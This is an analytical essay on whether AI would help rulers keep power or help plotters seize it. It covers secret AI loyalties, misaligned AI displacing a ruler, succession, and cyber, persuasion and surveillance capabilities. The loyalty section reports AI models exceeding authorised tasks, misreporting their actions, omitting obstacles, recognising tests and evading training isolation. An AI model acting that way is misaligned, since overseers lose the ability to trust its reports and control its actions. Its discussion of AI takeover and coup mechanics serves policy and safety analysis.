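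Secret loyalties would endanger a ruler too. His supplier, a foreign intelligence service or his own security chief could arrange for his AI systems to change sides in a crisis. Davidson expects such loyalties to become possible before AI systems can hide aims of their own, because a company could use a huge number of AI systems to design and test the deception. The first disloyal systems might therefore be serving a human rival rather than aims of their own.

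### One fault in every unit

A human army gives a ruler some protection against total betrayal, because officers differ. Suppose a ruler has ten divisions, each with a 10% chance of turning on him in a crisis, and he falls if at least six rebel. If the commanders decide independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one division rebels, but six or more would rebel only about once in 7,000 crises.

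Now suppose the same AI model commands all ten divisions, with a 10% chance that somebody has compromised it. The chance of any rebellion falls from 65% to 10%, but all ten divisions would now rebel together, so the ruler's chance of falling is also 10%. Real commanders do not decide independently, since they watch one another for signs of who will win, so the comparison understates the risk that human commanders will rebel together. But it shows how a ruler could face far fewer mutinies and still be less safe.

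Davidson made a similar point to AXRP, saying that if all of a country's military systems came from one AI project, that project would be a "single point of failure". To protect democracies, he and his colleagues recommend buying from several independent providers, and the same measure would also help a dictator. If three suppliers each had a 10% chance of being compromised, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least two being compromised would be only about 3%.

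But this would bring back the rival forces that AI was supposed to make unnecessary. The three systems might work badly together, and the ruler would have three groups of engineers to watch. The systems also might not fail independently if their suppliers used the same components or hired from the same small pool of specialists.

### Machines with aims of their own

An AI system could also turn on a ruler without serving any human rival. Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Davidson conceded on the podcast AXRP that if a president built his power on AI that only seemed aligned, the AI would eventually replace him. Davidson and colleagues write that a coup that relied on misaligned AI might succeed temporarily, until the AI systems seized power for themselves. They think people are less likely to use systems that are obviously misaligned,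 so the danger would come from systems that had behaved well.

Filan, the podcast's host, hoped that doubts about their own AI would deter plotters. If a company head can train a model to hide its loyalty from everyone else, it might also be hiding something from him. Filan thought that even a one-in-20 chance of handing the world to a machine should worry someone who already had a comfortable life.

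Davidson was not convinced, because he thought the company could have much better tests than outsiders and might have been willing to release the model anyway. But he agreed that a plotter would probably have to push AI into the army faster than other companies did, and that fear of misalignment might prevent this.

A dictator has less to lose than a company head. Coup leaders have faced a roughly 9% chance of being ousted each year, according to an estimate from Zhu's data, and many fallen dictators end up dead or in prison. A one-time 5% risk of losing everything to an AI could therefore look like a good trade to a dictator, though it would be a terrible one for everyone else.

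### Whether anyone can verify what a model is loyal to

The best recent evidence on how well developers can check a model's obedience is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or only pretends to share the aims it was trained to have. The UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research also tested the model. Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out before they act, but InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that this had become substantially less useful.

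On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks during OpenAI's own testing and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within limits, and that OpenAI still had to investigate why.

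The tests found the problem before the release, which could reassure a ruler. But OpenAI had trained the model itself and could examine every part of it, and still got less obedience than it wanted. Jain described a trade-off between a model that persists when a task is difficult and one that stops to ask permission. A general faces a similar choice between bold and cautious officers. So AI may not remove the conflict between competence and obedience as neatly as the argument for replacing commanders assumes.

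OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports, its reasoning was harder to monitor in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

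The last of these matters most to a ruler. If a model can tell a test from real use, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in a crisis. This is much like the dictator's dilemma, in which an officer who knows an informer is listening will praise the ruler whatever he thinks.

Catching disobedience as it happens is also difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model, which should have been offline during training, reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. South Korea's legislators voted down martial law in about the same time, so a ruler whose guards had changed sides might not have that long.

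These models overstepped or misreported while doing ordinary work, and none was secretly serving a rival. A system built only to guard a palace might be easier to test because it would do fewer things. But a deliberately hidden loyalty would probably be harder to find than failures like these, because someone would have designed it to pass the tests.

### Fewer people to fear

AI would therefore move the loyalty problem to fewer people and to the machines, unless somebody finds a reliable way to verify what a model will do. Some rulers would still gain a lot. A few dozen engineers, like the technicians who keep robots working, are easier to watch than thousands of officers, and they have no troops to lead into the capital. But each engineer could do more damage than a colonel, and the ruler would understand less of their work. A dictator who came up through the army can judge another general,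 but he would need a second engineer to help him judge an AI engineer, and he would have to trust that person too.

The gain would be largest in a country with its own AI industry, where the ruler could have competing teams check each other. A dictator who imported his AI systems would depend on a foreign supplier instead of his own colonels, and might be safe for as long as the supplier's government wanted him in power.

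The loyalty problem also connects keeping power with taking it. If a few engineers redirected a ruler's automated army, he would lose power and they would have seized a state without recruiting any soldiers. A reliable test of the machines' loyalty would protect him against this. In a democracy, the same test would let a legislature check whether the machines would obey the law or the president.

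## Whether AI removes the problem of succession

Even a ruler whose guards and generals never betrayed him would grow old and die. He would have to decide whether to name an heir, who might undo his policies after his death. Some writers think AI could remove this problem by continuing to carry out a ruler's wishes after he dies. How much this would prolong dictatorships depends partly on how often a ruler's death ends his regime today, which is less often than many people expect.

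### The danger of naming an heir

A ruler who names an heir gives that person a reason to want him gone, and the title attracts supporters who could help remove him. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem. If the ruler names nobody, his allies can expect a fight when he dies. They have less reason to stay loyal as he ages, because he cannot promise that anyone will reward them after his death, and some may try to seize power before their rivals do. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call the lack of an agreed heir the coordination problem.

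Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan tried to manage his own succession. In 2019 he gave the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, but continued to chair the country's Security Council. When protests broke out in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested powerful people linked to him. The people a ruler passes over can be as dangerous as the heir. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, also describe rulers who got into trouble before handing over power. Many observers think Hosni Mubarak's plan to pass power to his son turned much of Egypt's elite against him before the 2011 revolution. Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him.

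### Why kings preferred sons

The economist Gordon Tullock argued that a ruler should choose an heir young enough to wait. A king's 25-year-old son can expect a long reign after his father dies naturally, but a brother of nearly the king's age may never rule unless he seizes the throne soon. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him, forced him to abdicate or killed him in a civil war.

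| | Eldest son inherits | Elite elects the monarch | Brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap to successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Kokkonen and Sundell found that even within the same state, the risk of deposition was about 66% lower in periods when the eldest son inherited than in periods when the elite elected the monarch. Lasting differences between states therefore can't explain the result, but kings may have changed the rules in their sons' favor when they were already unusually secure.

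Inheritance by brothers did worst even though it made the next king obvious. That suggests monarchs had more to fear from an impatient heir than from uncertainty about who would follow them. But inheritance by sons sometimes put a child or an incompetent on the throne. States that used it were at first more likely to lose their monarch to a foreign enemy, and this disadvantage became an advantage only after two or three centuries.

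### Written rules in modern dictatorships

Few modern dictators follow the example of these kings. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession*, Lee (2026) finds that between 1966 and 2023 authoritarian regimes had a formal successor only about 21% of the time, and a hereditary one about 3% of the time.

Yet planning seems to help regimes last. Meng (2017), in *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, studied 47 African countries from 1960 to 2005. Regimes with a written succession rule and a clear successor were significantly more likely to go through several changes of leader, whether or not they had a long-standing ruling party. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, adds that these rules work best when they name the vice-president, because a successor needs enough resources to deter challengers and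 the vice-president has them.

But autocrats may name successors because they already feel safe. Sharman finds that they are less likely to have a vice-president when the risk of a coup is high. Lee argues from a game-theory model that naming an heir usually endangers the ruler, because rivals may strike before the heir becomes too strong. Lee and Meng could both be right, since a succession rule could help a regime outlive its leader but make the leader's last years more dangerous. That would explain why so many rulers refuse to name an heir.

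### How often regimes survive a ruler's death

A ruler's death seldom brings down his regime, even without a succession plan. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. Their summary in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, reports that 87% of the regimes were intact the following year and 76% were still in power five years later. When rulers left in other ways, such as through coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%.

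This comparison makes natural death look safer than it is, because many coups and revolts are attempts to end the regime. A fairer comparison is with how often regimes collapse in ordinary years. The median regime in Geddes and colleagues' data lasted 14 years. If the risk is constant, that implies about a 5% chance of collapse in any one year and 22% over five years. After a ruler's natural death, 13% of regimes collapsed within a year and 24% within five years. A death therefore seems to make the next year more dangerous but to add little risk over five years. The effect may be somewhat larger than these figures suggest, because autocrats who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, and their regimes were probably more stable than most.

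That sturdiness also helps to explain the result. A ruler who dies in office has usually kept his allies' support to the end, and those allies have good reason to agree on a successor quickly because they want to keep their privileges. Where power depended on one man, without a strong party or army behind him, 22% of regimes collapsed when he died, compared with 6% of more institutionalised regimes. If a usurper used machines to free himself from his party and his generals, the risk of his regime collapsing at his death would probably be closer to 22%.

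### When the regime survives but its policies change

The Soviet and Chinese Communist parties both stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, so someone counting regimes would record no change. But Khrushchev's release of prisoners and Deng's farming reforms, which Caplan emphasised, greatly changed people's lives.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find a milder version of this pattern more widely. Repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, most of all when he had ruled for at least 20 years and held power personally. They caution that this easing may only be a return to normal, because repression usually increases towards the end of a long reign. It can also be temporary. In the Soviet Union, Brezhnev reversed much of Khrushchev's liberalisation.

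Mao had tried to prevent such a change. He chose Hua Guofeng to succeed him, and in 1977 Hua's supporters promised to uphold whatever decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. Deng pushed Hua aside within two years, partly by quoting Mao's own advice to "seek truth from facts". Deng and his colleagues introduced term limits to prevent another Mao, but Xi removed the limit on the presidency in 2018.

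*In the Shadows of Great Men*, by Jiang, Xi and Xie, argues that ageing leaders' efforts to manage their succession restrain later leaders, but not permanently. The claim about AI is that it could make this restraint permanent.

### Storing a ruler's goals

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, divides this task into preserving a set of goals and getting AI systems to act on them. A written will is a poor way to preserve goals, because it covers only the situations its author thought of. An AI system could instead spend years questioning the ruler about difficult cases, and his successors could consult it after his death. If scientists learned to emulate a human brain on a computer, they could preserve the ruler's whole mind and ask it directly.

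Copying would protect the stored goals from damage. If each copy has a 1% chance of corruption and the system always follows the majority, the chance that most copies are corrupt is about one in 3,400 with three copies and about one in 100,000 with five. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the regime would have to keep them in different places and protect them from anyone who could alter them all at once.

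Acting on the goals is harder, because an AI system's own goals might gradually change as it keeps learning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original system for every important decision and giving it only the information it needs. Several copies could learn the facts in different ways, debate and vote. Systems doing routine work could regularly return to a tested state, while other systems monitored them for dangerous mistakes.

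They consider the problem of preserving information close to solved in principle, but are less certain about keeping AI systems faithful. They also say that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals its founders could not change.

An AI system with no ambitions of its own could also be a safer heir than a person, because it could wait even more patiently than a king's son. It might reassure the ruler's allies as well. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people who disagree could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise. A ruler and his generals might build one that guaranteed the generals' positions after his death, which would give them less reason to fight over the succession.

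But people around the ruler could still try to trigger the handover early. A machine that takes command when he dies has to rely on somebody's report of his death, and plotters could send a false one. They could also hide a real death to gain time. A Carnegie Endowment (2015) commentary notes that North Korea took more than two days to announce Kim Jong-il's death, and argues that the fate of such regimes depends on which faction acts first.

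### Who decides what the ruler meant

Deng's use of Mao's words shows how people can turn a founder's instructions against his policies. A machine might be more honest, but it would still have to interpret the instructions. Suppose a ruler orders his state always to protect its farmers, and 60 years later factories produce nearly all the food. The machine could support the few remaining farmers, secure the food supply or preserve villages where nobody farms any more. Even if it had spent years asking the ruler questions, it might have to guess which of these he cared about.

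A fresh copy of his mind might not settle the matter. The copy would need to learn what had changed over 60 years before it could answer, and learning this might change its views, as it could have changed his. If the regime prevented the copy from learning, its answers would be consistent, but it would not understand the question.

A regime could avoid some of these dilemmas by stopping social and technological change, an extreme option that Finnveden and colleagues discuss. This might work for a government that dominated the world, but a dictator with foreign rivals would fall behind them, as Caplan expected isolated regimes to do.

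Living rulers also change their minds. Mao named Lin Biao as his successor in 1969, but Lin died in 1971 while fleeing the country after an alleged plot against Mao. A ruler who fixed his goals in an AI system would want to correct such mistakes. If he kept a way to change the goals, somebody else might learn to use it, perhaps while he was ill. If he gave it up, the system might act against his wishes because it still pursued what he had wanted ten years earlier. He might put off the choice as long as possible and die before making it.

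### Keeping the ruler alive

If life extension kept a ruler alive, nobody would need to interpret a dead man's wishes. Rulers have long sought it, with poor results. 80,000 Hours mentions Chinese emperors who tried elixirs of immortality, some probably poisonous, and Kim Il-sung, who received blood transfusions from young Koreans. Nazarbayev spent millions of dollars of state money on research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

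AI might speed up this research, but faster thinking alone would not show whether medicine can stop ageing, because researchers would still have to test treatments on people. Confirming that a drug adds decades to human life could take decades, unless they found a reliable early sign that it was working. A 70-year-old dictator would also need a treatment that helped people who were already old.

If it did work, his allies might be more loyal, because he could reward them for another century. But Tullock's patient heir waits because he expects to inherit, and the son of a king who never aged would have to overthrow his father or give up hope of ruling.

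### How much time succession adds

Most autocrats would gain less time in power from avoiding natural death than from eliminating disloyalty. Natural deaths account for about 7% of exits in Sudduth and Bell's data, so preventing them would lengthen the average tenure by about 8% if the other risks stayed constant. Preventing every forced exit except foreign overthrow would lengthen it by about half. Sandberg's estimate of four extra years from preventing natural death is higher but still modest.

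Long-serving rulers would gain more. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that since the Cold War, half of the personalist leaders who were at least 65 and had ruled for at least 20 years died in office. An AI-assisted ruler safe from his soldiers and generals would be in a similar position. Suppose a new ruler is 50 and will die at 80 if nobody removes him.

| Yearly risk of removal | Average rule if he dies at 80 | Average rule if he never dies |
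|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8.2 years | 8.3 years |
| 4% | 17.7 years | 25 years |
| 1% | 26 years | 100 years |

If a ruler faced a typical junta's risk of being removed from power, immortality would add about two months to his time in office. If that risk were 1% a year, immortality would add 74 years, because death would otherwise be the main limit on his rule.

These figures measure one man's time in office. Regimes already survive most rulers' natural deaths, so AI that preserved a ruler's goals would prolong his policies more than it prolonged the regime. For someone living under Stalin or Mao, whether those policies outlasted him could matter more than which party was in power in 1990.

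However, a successor who wanted different policies could switch off the system that stored the dead ruler's goals unless machines or people stopped him. An AI executor could therefore preserve the ruler's policies only if the regime had already made its enforcers obedient and its insiders loyal even without the ruler's supervision.

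## Which capabilities are likely to arrive first

To keep power through machines, a ruler needs AI systems that can use force and a way to verify whom they obey. By late 2026 neither was good enough, but AI had become far better at hacking and surveillance. If the tools that help plotters arrive years before those that help rulers, AI may at first cause more coups, while the opposite order may at first lengthen existing rulers' reigns.

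Capability tests are only part of the evidence about when a model could affect a coup, because institutions may take years to deploy it.

### Hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts. These samples are too small to rank the two models, and Mythos Preview's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

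The simulation is also easier than a well-defended network. AISI says its simulations have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. In a real plot, one alarm could expose the whole conspiracy. As of May 2026, no model had finished AISI's other simulation, of an industrial control system, which is closer to what plotters would face in trying to shut down a power station.

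Newer models have stronger cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said the company could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI designated Critical. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular worked with OpenAI on these tests, but its results support OpenAI's judgment that the model was a large advance.

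Hacking probably helps plotters more than rulers for now, because plotters can use it to delay a government's response without the government having to install anything first. A ruler can use it to spy on opponents, but he already has police and informers for that. Plotters might not keep the advantage for long. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in cyber capability, and it later measured a smaller gap. But the later measurement predates the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the gap may have widened again.

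### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a later experiment, AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

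AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. When participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence.

AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters seems to come mostly from volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

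This evidence doesn't show that AI could persuade a colonel to commit treason, because the participants were paid volunteers who discussed policy with strangers and did not risk prison. But plotters mainly need officers to believe for a few hours that other units have joined, and a flood of confident messages, even false ones, could help convince them. The government's defenders could send just as many messages, unless the plotters had better AI or had cut the defenders' communications.

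Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would hardly matter in a coup that lasted one night, but a ruler would have to keep persuading people, which would be easier if he controlled the chatbots they used every day. Persuasion could help with taking power as well as keeping it, since an elected president who was slowly removing checks on the office would have time for repeated conversations before the seizure was complete.

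### Planning and weapons design

Davidson told AXRP that he expects AI to become good at political strategy somewhat later than at coding and maths. A program passes or fails its tests, so a developer can let a model try millions of times and reward it for success. Political strategy is harder to train this way because a plan plays out once, over months, while much else in society is changing. Persuasion is easier to learn than strategy because training data contains huge numbers of conversations that show what changes people's minds. Davidson thinks developers might eventually extract lessons about strategy from history, or let AI practise in simple artificial environments.

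A shortage of feedback should hold back AI's advice on coups more than its advice on staying in power. A ruler decides every month which officials to promote and which protests to break up, and he can see what happens next. Successful coups are rare and differ from one another. AI might therefore become a good adviser to dictators before it becomes a good adviser to plotters.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up research most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics, and least where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Weapons research involves both kinds of work. AI could quickly improve the software that steers a group of drones, but engineers would still have to test a new motor or explosive, and someone would have to mass-produce the weapon. Better weapons design would matter most to the head of an AI company,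 who has no army. A president or general already has access to weapons and mainly needs people or machines willing to use them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department centred on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, but talks broke down that September over the use of Claude on a military AI platform. The department wanted to use Claude "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Fortune (2026) reports that the company enforced these limits through its contracts and through safeguards in its models.

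In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Amodei, 2026). He objected to mass surveillance because AI could do it, writing that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because the best AI was "simply not reliable enough", and thought such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence. So in his view, AI was ready for mass surveillance before it was ready to replace soldiers. Amodei had reason to present his company as responsible, but he probably had little to gain by telling a large customer that its product was not good enough.

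In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, barring military contractors from using its products in defence work. It had never before applied this label to an American company. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as "illegal and baseless", according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements.

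Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September a court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

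Even a final victory for Anthropic might not establish that companies can impose such limits. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, by Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation in Homeland Security News Wire, notes that the San Francisco ruling protected the company's public statements. The court did not decide whether the company's choices about how customers use its technology are themselves protected speech. Guariglia criticises Congress for leaving Americans' privacy up to private companies.

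A safeguard that stops a model during an operation could also stop it from carrying out an illegal order. A government that removes such safeguards for ordinary military reasons makes its AI systems more useful to a later president who wants to ignore the law. One company's refusal can delay this, but the government can look for another supplier, and Amodei offered to help with the transition. Nothing in the dispute suggests that the Pentagon wanted Claude for a coup, and "any lawful purpose" would not include one.

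### Drones and ground robots

The war in Ukraine shows how far armed machines are from replacing soldiers. Some drones can fly the last stretch to a target by themselves after a person has chosen it, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Late in 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots, and in 2025 another said it had captured soldiers the same way. People controlled the machines remotely in both operations.

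If every robot needs an operator, a ruler with 1,000 robots still needs about 1,000 people willing to use them. The operators might find it easier to fire on a crowd through a screen than from across a street, but they could still refuse. Someone could also jam the radio links they depend on. Remote control mainly protects a ruler's enforcers from injury, and he would need autonomous robots to protect himself against enforcers who disobey or turn on him.

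Production speed would limit the size of even a fully autonomous force. If a country needed 100,000 robots and its factories made 1,000 a month, building the full force would take more than eight years. Plotters who needed only 500 to seize the capital could have them within weeks of the first deliveries, if they controlled those units and the rest of the army stayed out.

### Nine capabilities in late 2026

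The second column of the table is a judgment about each capability by itself. In practice, a plotter or ruler would use several together.

| Capability | Which step it mainly helps | What AI could do | How far institutions had deployed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Taking power | Complete some long simulated attacks; find unknown flaws in real systems | The US military used Claude in cyber operations, according to Amodei |
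| Persuasion | Both | Beat human experts in short text conversations | Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports of political campaigns and covert influence operations using it |
| Strategic planning | Both | Help with military planning; its skill at planning a coup is unproven | Military staff used it, with people making the decisions |
| Weapons design | Taking power, mostly for people without an army | Speed up software and simulation more than physical testing | Little public evidence, since much of this work is secret |
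| Mass surveillance | Keeping power | Combine scattered records and recognise faces | Chinese police already used facial recognition widely |
| Administrative automation | Keeping power, and executive coups | Analyse documents and do some office work | Officials used it as an assistant; no state ran without them |
| Autonomous armed force | Both | Guide some weapons to a target; too unreliable to replace soldiers | Ukraine used partly autonomous weapons |
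| Verified loyalty | Both | Pass many tests of obedience, though models may recognise the tests | No army had a proven way to verify it |
| Replacement of the workforce | Keeping power | Do some office work but much less physical work | US unemployment was below 5% in May 2026 |

Administrative automation could help with both taking and keeping power, because a sitting president could use it before the seizure was complete. A colonel outside the government would gain much less from it. Davidson and colleagues warn that loyal AI in government could help with censorship, propaganda and targeting opponents even if the army had no robots, and that this could eventually lead to an executive coup.

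The evidence on verified loyalty has improved but is still weak. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many warnings for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A ruler relying on a model for protection would want to know whether it would ever betray him, and a drop in warnings during routine work does not show that.

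### Why the tools may arrive in stages

A plotter can use hacking, persuasion or strategic advice without the target's permission, so these tools might spread as soon as the models are good enough. The tools that help rulers most, such as automated ministries and robot armies, can't be used until a government procures them.

Software also improves faster than machines. Developers can copy a better model to millions of computers in a day, but factories have to build each robot, and soldiers have to learn where it breaks down. AI could speed up design and help run the factories. Mines, power supplies and new production lines would take longer to build, although a country with a large drone industry would start well ahead.

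Surveillance is the main AI tool that rulers do not have to wait for, because many governments already have the cameras, phone records and police databases it needs. They can add better software without replacing the people who make arrests. Surveillance was the first AI tool for taking or keeping power to be widely deployed, and it has already helped Chinese police prevent unrest. But it is one of the weaker tools, and research has not shown that digital repression makes dictatorships last much longer.

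### Three possible orders

If hacking and a few automated units made coups much easier ten years before AI could run the police and ministries, plotters would take power more often, but they would have to govern with people who could still desert them. For that decade, AI would change the taking of power more than the keeping of it.

To benefit from the later tools, a usurper would have to stay in power until they arrived. If the gap were ten years, a junta with a 12% chance of losing power each year would have about a 28% chance of lasting that long. That would fall to about 6% if the new seizure tools doubled the yearly risk by helping the next plotters. A president who had carried out a self-coup and faced a 4% yearly risk would have about a two-in-three chance.

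If the tools for keeping power arrive first, governments would automate surveillance and administration before hacking or robots gave plotters much help. Today's autocrats would benefit most because they could get these tools without taking new risks. Officers would find it harder to organise coups against them, so seizures could become rarer even as reigns became longer. This scenario most clearly supports the view that AI changes keeping power more than taking it.

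Democracies would get the same tools, and at first these might make them safer from military plots. But if an elected president later turned against the courts, the government would already know who was likely to resist. In a democracy, tools for keeping power can therefore be used for an executive coup without any change in the technology.

A reliable, obedient robot force would help someone seize power and then protect them from the next attempt, so both capabilities would arrive together. If it arrived before institutions had settled whom it should obey, whoever was in office at the time might have both advantages. In a democracy, who holds office could depend on little more than the date of the last election. Which step AI changes more would then matter less for policy, because limits on who could command the robots would reduce both dangers.

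The evidence from late 2026 fits a mixture of these orders. Surveillance came early and helps rulers somewhat. Hacking and persuasion improved quickly and could help plotters somewhat, but the machines that could replace human enforcers for either group were still unreliable. AI may therefore first change how autocrats keep power. Its largest effect on taking power in democracies may come later, when a small automated force is available but people still do most government work. The change towards very long rule would come later still.

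This forecast assumes that the gaps between these stages last for years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, a ten-year gap between seizure tools and entrenchment tools would last one year, and 88% of usurpers with a 12% yearly risk of losing power would still hold it when the gap ended. But the gap would shrink that much only if factories and governments also moved ten times as fast, and the same paper predicts that human institutions will lag behind.

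## How expected harm changes when rule lasts longer

Whichever tools arrive first, we can compare a likelier seizure with a longer rule only by putting both on the same scale. The simplest way is to multiply three quantities:

expected harm = chance of seizure × harm per year × average years of rule

The chance of seizure is the probability that somebody seizes the country within a stated period, such as the next ten years. Harm per year is how much worse off people are each year than they would have been without the seizure, in whatever unit we choose. If the hazard rate is constant, the average length of rule is 1 divided by that rate, so a hazard rate of 10% a year gives an average of 10 years. With a 2% chance of seizure and 50 units of harm a year, the expected harm is 0.02 × 50 × 10, or 10 units.

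The formula leaves out deaths in failed coups and in the wars that remove rulers. It also leaves out any harm after the usurper falls, although another autocrat often follows. It assumes that each year of rule does the same harm and that the ruler is equally likely to fall in any year. Finally, it assumes that the chance of a seizure doesn't depend on how long the rule would last, although plotters who expect to be safe in office have more reason to try.

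### Why the last danger matters most

In this invented example, a ruler has a 6% risk each year of losing power to insiders, 2% to revolt, 3% to death and 1% to foreign force. The table shows what happens if he deals with these risks in turn.

| Dangers that remain | Total yearly hazard | Average rule |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 12% | About 8 years |
| Death and foreign force | 4% | 25 years |
| Foreign force | 1% | 100 years |
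| Foreign force, cut to a tenth | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

Ending the risks from insiders and revolt lowers the hazard by eight percentage points and adds about 17 years to the ruler's expected time in power. Cutting the foreign risk last lowers the hazard by less than one point but adds 900 years, because the other three risks are already gone. If the ruler had cut the foreign risk first, he would have gained about eight months.

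Robot police and obedient machine commanders could help protect a ruler against insiders and revolt, but in this example that protection only triples the length of his rule. To reach 100 years, he would also have to stop ageing or leave behind an AI system that carried on his policies. To reach 1,000, he would have to deal with threats from other countries as well.

Replacing the insiders with machines could also create a new danger. If the machines had a 0.4% chance each year of failing or betraying the ruler, the total hazard in the last row would rise to 0.5%, and the average rule would fall from 1,000 years to 200. To rule for a very long time, he would therefore have to keep every danger low at once, including any that his own methods create.

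### Why foreign states remain a danger

Automating a country's army and police does not remove the threat from its neighbours' armies. Hitler was secure at home, yet his "Thousand-Year Reich" ended in military defeat after less than 13 years, as Caplan noted for Econlib (2005). Automation might help a ruler win wars, but his rivals could automate too.

Other states could therefore still prevent lock-in in a single country, though Davidson and colleagues note that states might sign non-interference treaties that were themselves locked in. 80,000 Hours suggests a more hostile version, in which AI lets states make commitments they can never break and a regime uses threats to extort permanent recognition. Neither requires the ruler to conquer anyone. Nuclear weapons already make some governments very risky to invade, so a usurper in a nuclear power might begin with a foreign hazard well below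 1%.

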